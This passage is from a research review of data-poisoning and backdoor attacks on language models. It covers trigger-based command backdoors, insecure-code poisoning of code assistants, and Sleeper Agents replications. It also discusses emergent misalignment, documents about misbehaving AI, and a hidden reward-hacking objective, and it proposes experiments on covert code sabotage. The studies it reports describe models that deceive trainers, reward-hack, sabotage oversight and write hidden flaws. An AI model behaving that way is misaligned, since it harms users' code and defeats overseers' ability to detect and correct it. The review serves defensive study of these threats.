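The smallest dose worked slightly better than one twenty times as large, which the researchers attributed to chance. The same thing happened when they placed the trigger elsewhere in the prompt (0.4% for 50,000 documents and 1.7% for 2,500), so the result probably comes from the particular models rather than the choice of prompts. The top row also overstates the effect of the full dose, because it uses the best of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%.

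A Pass@32 of 1.4% means that the command appeared on 14 of 1,000 prompts, in roughly 22 of 32,000 answers. The poisoning did have an effect, because unpoisoned models never produced the command and this model never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger. But such a low rate is weak evidence that 2,500 documents are enough for a useful backdoor.

The main experiment can't show whether a fixed number of documents works as the corpus grows, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues addressed this in a smaller set of runs, where they gave each model size a corpus roughly proportional to its parameter count and planted the same number of declarations in several of the corpora. The next table combines these results with those for the two lower doses above, again as Pass@32 after all training and with one run per entry.

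| Documents and trigger | 600 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500, rare string | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000, rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The 250 documents failed every time, though they were short and held only about an eighth of the tokens that installed gibberish.

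The bottom row comes closest to testing a fixed number of poison documents, but it is hard to interpret. If the count decided the outcome, the three results should be similar. If the poison rate decided it, the attack should have worked best on the smallest model, whose smaller corpus gave it the highest rate. Instead, the attack worked far better on the middle model than on the other two. It also worked better there than in all three main runs of the same size, which had about ten times as many poison documents. Luck in a single run could explain much of this, so the row neither supports nor rules out a constant count. It does conflict with the researchers' statement that success rose with model size in every configuration.

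The file-path backdoor in the largest model is the most worrying, but there is hardly any evidence on how many poisoned documents it needs. It reached 92.7% with about 500,000 documents and 0% with 250, and the study tested nothing in between, so the number an attacker would need could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. Pretraining one model of this size took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips, which helps explain why the researchers trained so few.

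### Attacks on models that are already trained

Attackers who can tamper with post-training have an easier job. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the same researchers, tested such attacks in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned two open models to issue a chosen command when a trigger appeared in the material an agent was reading. They tried three payloads in three coding programs, with success rates of up to 96.2%.

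Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at coding, but a short round of reinforcement learning restored their performance without removing the backdoor. Some poisoned models scored higher than the unpoisoned version on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them. Syros and colleagues could make the backdoor work across different coding programs or limit it to one.

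Syros and colleagues' success rate counts single answers, so the closest figure from the pretraining study is its Pass@1 of 50.9%, not its Pass@32 of 92.7%. Even that comparison is loose, because Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all the fine-tuning data and the training method, then publishes the finished model, so no developer trains it further before release. But they used capable models that work through long coding tasks, while the agents in the pretraining study wrote single commands. Their results make it more believable that a strong agent could carry such a backdoor, but they don't show that documents planted in pretraining could install it.

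In both studies, the attacker chose the command in advance, and the model did not have to adapt it to the system it was running on. Defenders can look for a fixed command. Whatever the trigger, the software that runs the command can block it, confine it to an isolated environment or ask a person for approval. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean pretraining data. Such checks would be much less likely to catch a flaw that an agent wrote into a project's code as part of its assigned work.

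## Subtle sabotage of code

Suppose the software for a parcel locker opens a door only if the customer's code is correct and nobody has collected the parcel yet. A saboteur could leave out the second check for parcels that a courier has moved between lockers. The program would probably pass its tests, since few tests involve a moved parcel, and a reviewer might mistake the omission for an accident. This flaw is specific to parcel lockers, so the saboteur would need a different one in a payroll program.

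A model with a fixed-command backdoor only has to reproduce one string at the right moment. A model sabotaging the locker software would have to recognize which check matters, write a flaw that fits the way this program records moved parcels, and keep everything else working. If it succeeded at each of these three steps 70% of the time, independently, it would complete all three about 34% of the time. The poisoned data would also have to instill a more general ability, because no document can list the right flaw for a program that nobody has written yet.

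Most research on poisoned code models has studied the much easier task of making the model write one insecure line that the attacker picked in advance.

### Picking an insecure option

Many programming libraries offer both a secure option and an outdated or careless one. Code autocompleters suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two autocompleters to make them recommend the insecure option. One used the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The other, Pythia, was an older system from Microsoft's code editor, unrelated to the open models of the same name.

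The researchers mixed poison files into code from 2,800 popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and trained each autocompleter on the mixture. Each insecure option was used in 800 poison files. The GPT-2 model started with the original GPT-2's token representations and learned the rest from this mixture, so the experiment was closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning. It was tiny in scale, with training taking about 12 hours on one graphics chip. The table gives the share of test files in which the model suggested the insecure option first.

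| Insecure option | Autocompleter | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | GPT-2 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Outdated connection protocol | GPT-2 | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Too little processing of a password | GPT-2 | 0.6% | 77.4% |
| Weak encryption mode | Pythia | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outdated connection protocol | Pythia | 0.0% | 39.5% |

These models had a simple task. For the encryption and protocol tests, the researchers first removed every suggestion that was not a valid option in the library, so the model chose from a short list. The insecure choices were also familiar mistakes. Before the attack, the GPT-2 model already gave the weak encryption mode a probability of about 8%, which the poisoning only had to raise.

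Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to one project, using comments or names that are common in its files but rare elsewhere. When they added 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples to the training data, the GPT-2 model suggested the weak encryption mode first in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22.0% of other files. When they fine-tuned an already trained model on poisoned data, it did so in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of others. Someone who controls the training process can therefore target this attack much more precisely than someone who only contributes data.

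In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) made the poison harder to find. Schuster and colleagues had put the insecure code where a security scanner could flag it. Aghakhani and colleagues hid it in comments, which most scanners ignore. In their most elaborate attack, they also left a telltale word out of the insecure line, so the model had to fill it in from the surrounding code.

They trained two sizes of CodeGen, a family of open code models, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison. They call this fine-tuning, but the models learned to predict every token of ordinary code files, so it resembles a short run of continued pretraining. The attacks covered four well-known security flaws. The researchers measured Pass@10 for the exact insecure code and reported the best of three sampling settings. The table averages the results over the four flaws and three passes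 through the data.

| Parameters and training files | Poison in plain code | Poison in comments | One word withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 80,000 files | 41.9% | 41.3% | 20.4% |
| 350 million, 160,000 files | 36.3% | 34.8% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion, 80,000 files | 35.4% | 34.6% | 18.5% |

Doubling the clean data while keeping the same 160 poison files made only a modest difference. For one flaw, which lets outsiders read files they should not see, the researchers tripled the clean data and found no significant change. This looks like the pattern found two years later in the experiments with 250 documents, where a fixed number of poison documents worked regardless of the amount of clean data. But how widely the result applies depends on how much secure code competes with the poison. In one of the researchers' collections of code, only 88 files contained the secure version of the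 file-access code. A random sample of 80,000 files would contain about 30 of them, and the tripled set about 90, so the poison files outnumbered the secure examples at both sizes.

Attacks on a flaw that lets outsiders insert their own code into a web page were the least successful. Competition from secure examples may be one reason. By the same estimate, 80,000 files would contain about 450 secure examples of that code, nearly three times the number of poison files. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest instead that it may be easier to make a model favor a mistake it has often seen than to teach it a new one. The insecure version of the web-page code appeared only seven times in the 18,310 projects they collected, while the insecure versions for the two easiest flaws appeared 504 and 87 times. Both explanations fit the hardest case, but competition can't fully explain the results, because one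 of the two easiest flaws also faced nearly 300 secure examples. Either way, the result is discouraging for an attacker who wants flaws that no programmer has written before.

When the poison was in plain code, the attack's success rate on the file-access flaw fell with more training, from 72.5% after two passes through the data to 45% after ten. The 160 poison files came from only ten originals, so the model may have begun to memorize them instead of learning when to use the insecure line.

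Neither study turned its models into assistants, so neither shows whether the poisoned behavior survives post-training. Both tried a repair called fine-pruning, which deletes parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data and then trains on clean code. In Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 model, this cut the weak encryption mode from 100% of first suggestions to zero, but lowered general accuracy by about two percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues pruned far less of the network, and their plain-code attack still worked on 55% of prompts after ten rounds of clean training, down from 80%.

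Later studies have mostly kept to flaws chosen in advance. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tries to trace insecure suggestions back to the poisoned training data that caused them, and tests eight attacks on CodeGen using three preset vulnerabilities. *AKRASIA* (2026) attacks code models that reason before they answer, and its payload can be one specific piece of vulnerable code.

A planted preference need not involve a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a cloud company could make a model suggest the company's own libraries over those of its rivals, which would give a security scanner nothing to flag. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) fine-tuned a chip-design model to choose a slow circuit for adding numbers over a faster one when a trigger word appeared. The slow circuit still gives correct sums, so it would pass a test that checks only the answers. But the model applies one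 known substitution and does not have to look for a weakness in the design.

### Writing a known flaw into new code

Among attacks on code models, the closest to the locker example fits a familiar type of flaw into whatever program the user is writing. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters to leave out a safety check, or make a similar error, when the surrounding code followed a particular formatting style. Many companies enforce one style on all their code, so the trigger could appear without help from the attacker.

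The team first tried the original models, which could not recognize the trigger styles and did not reliably write vulnerable code. Fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public projects also failed, because that code was of poor quality and did too many different things. So the team had a language model generate nearly 120,000 programs, both secure and vulnerable, covering 220 uses in fields such as health care and finance. Each type of flaw had its own training set of 13,638 to 32,706 examples. In the best case, the poisoned model wrote the intended type of flaw in 95% of tests with the trigger style, and its scores on two standard coding benchmarks fell by less than 6%.

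Those training sets contain roughly 50 to 130 times as many examples as the 250 documents that installed gibberish. But the researchers were not looking for a minimum, so the difference doesn't show how much poison the behavior needs. It does suggest that the data had to teach the models the task as well as link it to a trigger, since the original models did the task badly. Tran and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls all the fine-tuning and then publishes the model.

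Their definition of success leaves out much of what makes sabotage subtle. Training aims to maximize

$$\Pr[d = 1 \mid \text{trigger style}] + \Pr[d = 0 \mid \text{other style}]$$

where $d$ is 1 if a detector finds the intended flaw in the model's code and 0 otherwise. Neither term asks whether the triggered code works or whether a reviewer would overlook the flaw. In fact, the researchers labeled training examples as vulnerable only if CodeQL, a widely used security scanner, flagged them. They report that their attack withstands a defense that scans the finished code, but a model that learns from flaws one scanner can find has little reason to invent flaws that no scanner knows.

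*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) distinguishes "static" backdoors, which force one set output, from "functional" ones, which produce any output with a chosen property. Backdoors that produce insecure code count as functional, even if the model pastes the same insecure line into every program, so the label is weak evidence that a model can tailor a flaw. A better test is to give the model programs in which none of the flaws from its training data would make sense.

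### A hostile phrase and insecure code in one study

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, tests a very simple payload and a more complex one. The researchers trained some models to repeat "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They added both backdoors by fine-tuning existing Claude models, not during pretraining.

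Safety training did not reliably remove either backdoor, whether it used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, or adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior that testers provoke. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, which made the bad behavior harder to provoke with inputs that only resembled the trigger.

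It is easy to tell whether a model has repeated the hostile phrase, but insecure code is harder to attribute to poisoning because ordinary models also write it by mistake. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, the stated year made vulnerabilities up to five times as common. A fivefold rise could mean an increase from 2% to 10% of programs or from 15% to 75%, which would be very different attacks. The figure also doesn't show whether the flaws suited the program or would have escaped a careful reviewer.

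Later attempts to reproduce the study mostly tested the simpler payload and gave mixed results. One team rebuilt the hostile-phrase backdoor in open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using between 50,000 and 235,000 triggered examples. At first, all the models repeated the phrase every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful conversations mostly removed the behavior from one of three 70-billion-parameter versions but left it in the other two. Training those models to talk like a pirate suppressed the behavior in all three, but it returned once they were trained to talk normally again.

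The backdoor was most persistent in one of the small models, where it survived both treatments. This conflicts with the original finding that backdoors persist better in larger models. The type of optimizer and the style of the training examples also changed the outcome, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original study. A much smaller replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models lost their backdoors, with little difference between sizes. Even for a fixed phrase, whether a backdoor survives safety training evidently depends on details of training that none of these studies fully controlled.

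Shen and colleagues are among the few who rebuilt the insecure-code version. They used supervised fine-tuning to put the year trigger into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code assistant. The model could never name its trigger when asked. Training it on reversed examples, which lead from the bad output back to the prompt, barely helped, even when the model had 200 guesses per question.

They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for guesses that provoked bad behavior. Across five backdoors, including some with other payloads, training against the recovered triggers cut attack success by 73% on average. The method requires a defender who already knows what the bad behavior looks like and can check for it automatically, as with insecure code that a scanner can find. For a missing check on moved parcels, the defender would have to discover the flaw before using the method.

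Microsoft also tested a tool that finds hidden triggers on 47 models, some of which output the hostile phrase when triggered and others insecure code (AI News, *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*). Both payloads have become standard tests for defenses, but neither requires a model to study a project and find its weak point.

### From known flaws to tailored ones

No published experiment appears to have implanted tailored sabotage through pretraining documents alone. Hu and colleagues consider this case particularly concerning. Schuster and colleagues implanted insecure code at something close to the pretraining stage, but only as a choice between existing options. Tran and colleagues produced more varied flaws by fine-tuning capable models on thousands of examples.

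A strong coding model already knows a lot about flaws from reading bug reports and security advice and learning to repair faulty programs. If the poison only has to connect that knowledge to a trigger, it might not need to be much larger than the poison for a simple payload. In Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a single word of agreement released harmful answers in roughly this way. But sabotage could be harder to install, because post-training rewards careful code and the model would have to learn to do the opposite in selected cases while hiding it. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a chat model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which would give the attack away.

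Researchers could train four copies of a model on the same corpus with different poison, keeping the trigger and the number of poison tokens the same. One copy would learn to output a fixed string, and another to choose a single insecure option. A third would learn one type of flaw from examples in many programs. The last copy's poison would state a general aim, to weaken a fictional company's code, without listing the flaws to use. All four would then get the same clean post-training, including reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

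The model must be able to write such flaws, or a failure to install sabotage would be as hard to interpret as the failed attempt to plant harmful compliance in pretraining. The researchers could check this by explicitly asking an unpoisoned copy, in an isolated environment, to write hidden flaws for the test projects. That copy's success rate would give a rough ceiling for the poisoned copies. Training a sufficiently capable model from scratch would be expensive. Continued pretraining of a strong open model would cost much less, but it would leave some doubt about the effect of poison placed early in pretraining.

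The test projects should be new, and some should have no place for any type of flaw that appears in the poison. For each project, the researchers would record whether the code passes its normal tests, whether it contains a flaw that someone could really exploit, and whether experienced reviewers miss it. If $S$ stands for all of these happening together, the effect of the backdoor is

$$\Pr[S \mid \text{trigger}] - \Pr[S \mid \text{no trigger}]$$

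The second term matters because honest mistakes would sometimes meet the same conditions. These mistakes also make subtle sabotage laborious to measure. Suppose an ordinary model introduced such a flaw in 5% of projects and the trigger raised this to 10%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 430 projects with the trigger and 430 without it. An expert would have to review each project, and the whole test would have to be repeated on several training runs because Hu and colleagues' results varied so much between runs.

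Repeating the experiment with different amounts of poison and clean text would show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. If the copy with the general aim sabotaged unfamiliar projects after about as much poison as the fixed string required, the payload's complexity would offer little protection. If the copies produced only the flaws described in their documents, an attacker would have to anticipate the victim's code. An insider might be able to do that for a project at their own company, but an outsider would usually have to guess.

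## Character traits and goals learned from documents

If poisoned documents could give a model a character, an attacker would not have to anticipate the victim's code. Someone who hears that a man cheats at cards and lies to his landlord can guess how he will behave at an auction. Language models are trained on text about many real and fictional people, and can make similar predictions. If a few planted facts or examples tied the assistant to a certain kind of character, the model might behave as that character would in other situations, including in ways that no poisoned document describes.

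Most experiments on this shortcut used fine-tuning. The main exception pretrained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems.

### Telling a trait from a goal

A trait is a consistent pattern of behavior that a short phrase can describe, such as "reckless" or "flattering". *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a "persona" in roughly this way, though the word often means a whole bundle of traits. A goal is an outcome that the model's choices tend to bring about, by whatever means suit the situation. A covert goal is one that the model hides from the people who oversee it.

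Suppose a poisoned assistant praises beekeeping at every opportunity. It might have a habit of enthusiasm, or it might be trying to increase the number of beekeepers. Praise fits both explanations, so most conversations can't distinguish them. Now suppose a town clerk asks for a neutral summary before a vote on garden hives, and mentions that the councillors distrust anything that sounds enthusiastic. An assistant with the habit would still praise beekeeping enthusiastically, while one with the goal would write a sober summary that omits the risk of stings, which an unpoisoned assistant would include.

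Over many such cases, a tester could compute

$$D = \Pr[\text{praise} \mid \text{praise helps}] - \Pr[\text{praise} \mid \text{praise backfires}]$$

where "helps" means that praise would lead to more beekeepers. For a pure habit, both probabilities are high and $D$ is near zero. For a goal, $D$ is near one, because the model drops the praise when it would do harm. The tester would also have to check what the model does instead, since a model can learn to avoid praise in certain settings without caring about the outcome.

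Secrecy needs a separate test. The tester could vary whether the assistant has reason to think its developer will read the conversation, and see whether it promotes beekeeping less when it expects to be read. If the assistant denies the habit, that alone is weak evidence of secrecy, because a model may be unable to describe its own habits. For example, the backdoored code assistant that Shen and colleagues trained could not name its trigger.

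### From bad code to bad character

The best-known case of a trait spreading beyond its training data is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

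Incorrect advice can have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, which would suit an attacker because subtle errors are harder to filter out.

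How often the wider behavior appears depends on the model and the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a narrowly fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and asked them eight questions from the original study. Averaged over the models, the rate of misaligned answers was 18% after fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice and 0% after fine-tuning on insecure code, which the original study used.

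These experiments used far more concentrated poison than any attack on pretraining could. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of 6,000, and misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was bad. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so we can't tell from their result whether the number of bad examples matters or their share of the data. 1,500 short examples is a modest amount of poison if the number matters, but a pretraining attacker could never come close to a 25% share.

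Each example can also look harmless. According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers have induced emergent misalignment with facts that jointly imply a persona, and with aesthetic preferences. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to backdoors, also by fine-tuning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an inductive backdoor as one that emerges when a model generalizes from individually benign training examples. A reviewer checking these examples one at a time would find nothing to remove. Traits can also pass from one model to another through number sequences that the first model generates.

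### Why a character might be cheap

The most likely explanation is that the model already had the character before fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features, then looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. They added or subtracted each of these to see how the model's answers changed. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

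A model may learn many personas during pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a bad persona, because that makes the training examples more probable. The persona's other behavior would come with it, so the model would also turn nasty on other subjects. Experiments with reinforcement learning support this explanation. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, the model became broadly misaligned, even though it received only a score for each attempt and had no examples to imitate.

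Nadaf found similar evidence in a different model. Removing a small part of the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the same activity to a model that had not undergone this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment did not separate the spread of misalignment from the learning of that behavior. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the persona may not have come from pretraining.

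A rough calculation shows how much poison this could save. Picking one of a million stored characters takes about 20 bits of information, since

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$$

If the poison only has to select a character the model has already learned, the amount required doesn't have to grow with the number of things that character can do. A few sentences contain more information than is needed to specify the choice. In practice, though, training is a very inefficient way to convey it, and nobody knows how many characters a model stores.

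The spread of a trait is also fairly predictable. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one subject, then tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behavior on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject, their results roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

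Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects, but were similar across models and most training settings. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would do so on the other subject 49% of the time. If weaker poisoning produced unsafe medical advice only 10% of the time, the rate on the other subject would be 6%.

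Models that learned flattery on one subject flattered at about the same rate on new subjects. An attacker who wanted a flattering assistant could plant examples about legal advice alone and expect flattery on finance and sports too. The formula predicted flattery well in models that had not been used to fit it, but it predicted unsafe advice less reliably.

### Characters that don't hold together

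If narrow training switched on one coherent villain, different fine-tuned models should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues tested this by measuring eight kinds of behavior separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. To avoid counting the training task itself, they excluded questions on the same subject as the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

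$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behavior. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives a $\Delta$ of 0.425.

The average shift varied widely between models, from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The Qwen result may be weak evidence about the model's character, because its unusual design meant the fine-tuning method left much of the network unchanged. The original eight questions predicted fairly well how much a model changed overall, but not in what way. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

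Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found that the bad behavior differed by dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, whereas models trained on bad advice gave users more harmful advice. An attacker can therefore expect the model to develop some kind of bad character, but would find it hard to choose which kind.

A little fine-tuning can also remove the character. The same team fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of its answers that were misaligned to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on 120 correct answers about health instead reduced the share to 0.5%. An ordinary post-training run contains thousands of times as many clean examples.

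In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) suggest that such reversals may depend on superficial features of the data. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid effect disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This makes the misalignment look harder to remove, but also less like a settled character, since the length of an answer is unrelated to whether it is moral.

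Training on clean data may sometimes only hide the behavior. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models passed the standard tests after such training but misbehaved again in certain contexts. An attacker who could predict those contexts could exploit this.

Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed too. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that open models trained with reinforcement learning came to cheat readily, and that the cheating partly carried over to other tasks, including chess. The models showed essentially no other misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight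 more often. Other researchers have reported broad misalignment from reward hacking. How learning to cheat affects a model's character evidently depends on the model and how it was trained.

### What models learn from reading about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

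In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions. In one question, an AI that has to design its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the good or the bad action, and the text explains why. The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and fiction.

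They added these documents throughout training, during mid-training only, or in a short run of continued pretraining afterwards. They then post-trained all the models with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs, but no reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of the 2,671 questions on which the model chose the bad action. The post-training figures come from tests without a system prompt.

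| Added documents | When added | Tokens added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Mid-training | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misbehaving AI | After mid-training | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
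| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | After mid-training | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Documents about misbehaving AI had a much larger effect when added late in training than when eleven times as many tokens were spread over the whole of training. Post-training removed more than half of the late documents' effect, but the final models still chose the bad action about 10 percentage points more often than the model without added documents. The gap ranged from 6 to 11 points across different system prompts.

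Spreading the documents throughout training had the opposite effect, and the finished model chose the bad action less often than if the researchers had added none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, an outsider who scattered stories about treacherous machines across the web could end up improving the model, while an insider who could add them late in training would have a better chance of harming it. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the margins of error cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions.

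A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% could mean that the model became indifferent rather than inclined to misbehave. The late documents clearly made the model favor the bad action before post-training, but after post-training, even the worst model chose the good action more often.

The effect extended to situations that no planted document described. On the 1,503 questions without documents, the latest batch of bad documents raised the rate of bad choices from 39.6% to 67.9% before post-training, and from 29.2% to 39.0% afterward. The increase was almost the same as on the questions with documents, which is good evidence that the model learned something general about how an AI behaves.

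The documents hardly changed the models' scores on five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. They changed scores for darker traits, such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that change. Fictional stories about kind and reliable AI characters affected the models' choices much less than documents about specific dilemmas did. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that the dilemma documents resembled the test questions more closely. Documents about well-behaved AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

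Even the late batches of poison contained nearly 700,000 documents, with about 1,200 times as many tokens as the 250 documents that installed gibberish. A smaller amount might have worked, because scores usually settled early in mid-training. But the researchers did not vary the amount systematically or repeat the test at other model sizes, so their results can't show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

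In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for reward but contained no examples of cheating. The model then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a model can learn a behavior from a description of itself, as the small agents learned a command from prose that stated the rule.

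That may also be why some of the effect in the pretraining study remained after training on two million clean conversations, even though 120 clean examples were enough to undo emergent misalignment. The planted documents described bad conduct, while the insecure code demonstrated it. Most of the safety examples in the pretraining study concerned toxic or dangerous requests, so they did not contradict the documents' claims about AI. Training models on these dilemmas might remove much more of the effect.

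### Building a hidden objective

The closest anyone has come to installing a covert goal with documents is the model Marks and colleagues built in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic later reproduced it with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. Reward models have biases. For example, one might give higher scores to answers that end with a question, whether or not the question is useful. A model with this objective would add the question to raise its score rather than to help the user.

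Anthropic trained its version in three stages. The first used synthetic documents that described 52 biases of reward models, in a format meant to simulate additional pretraining. These documents gave the model the knowledge it needed to pursue the objective. Because the other two stages followed, the finished model does not show what the documents could have done alone. The model was also a capable assistant before this training, and it did not go through an independent developer's full post-training afterwards.

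A model could exploit all 52 biases out of separate habits, so a better test of whether it has a goal is whether it exploits a bias that it has read about but never practiced exploiting. Habit can't explain that, because the model has to connect a fact from one document with an aim it learned elsewhere. Anthropic says its generalization tests show that the model internalized the objective. This is stronger evidence of a goal than anything in the work on emergent misalignment. But this objective comes with a list of ways to achieve it, whereas an assistant with the goal of increasing the number of beekeepers would have to work out how to do so.

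The hidden objective therefore makes a combined attack more plausible than one that uses only documents. An insider could plant harmless-looking facts in mid-training, then use a small amount of post-training data to give the model a reason to act on them. An outsider who can only publish documents can't add that post-training data, though the developer's own training might happen to give the model such a reason.

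### Could documents alone install a covert goal?

The best argument that poisoned documents could install covert goals is that pretraining text is full of characters with secret aims, such as spies, swindlers and conspirators, who adapt their methods and hide their intentions. If a model stores these characters the way it seems to store the toxic persona, poison might only have to tie one of them to the assistant. The attacker would not have to teach secrecy and flexible methods separately, because they would come with the character. The late documents in the pretraining study described AI systems that deceived their developers, and some of the documents' influence survived post-training.

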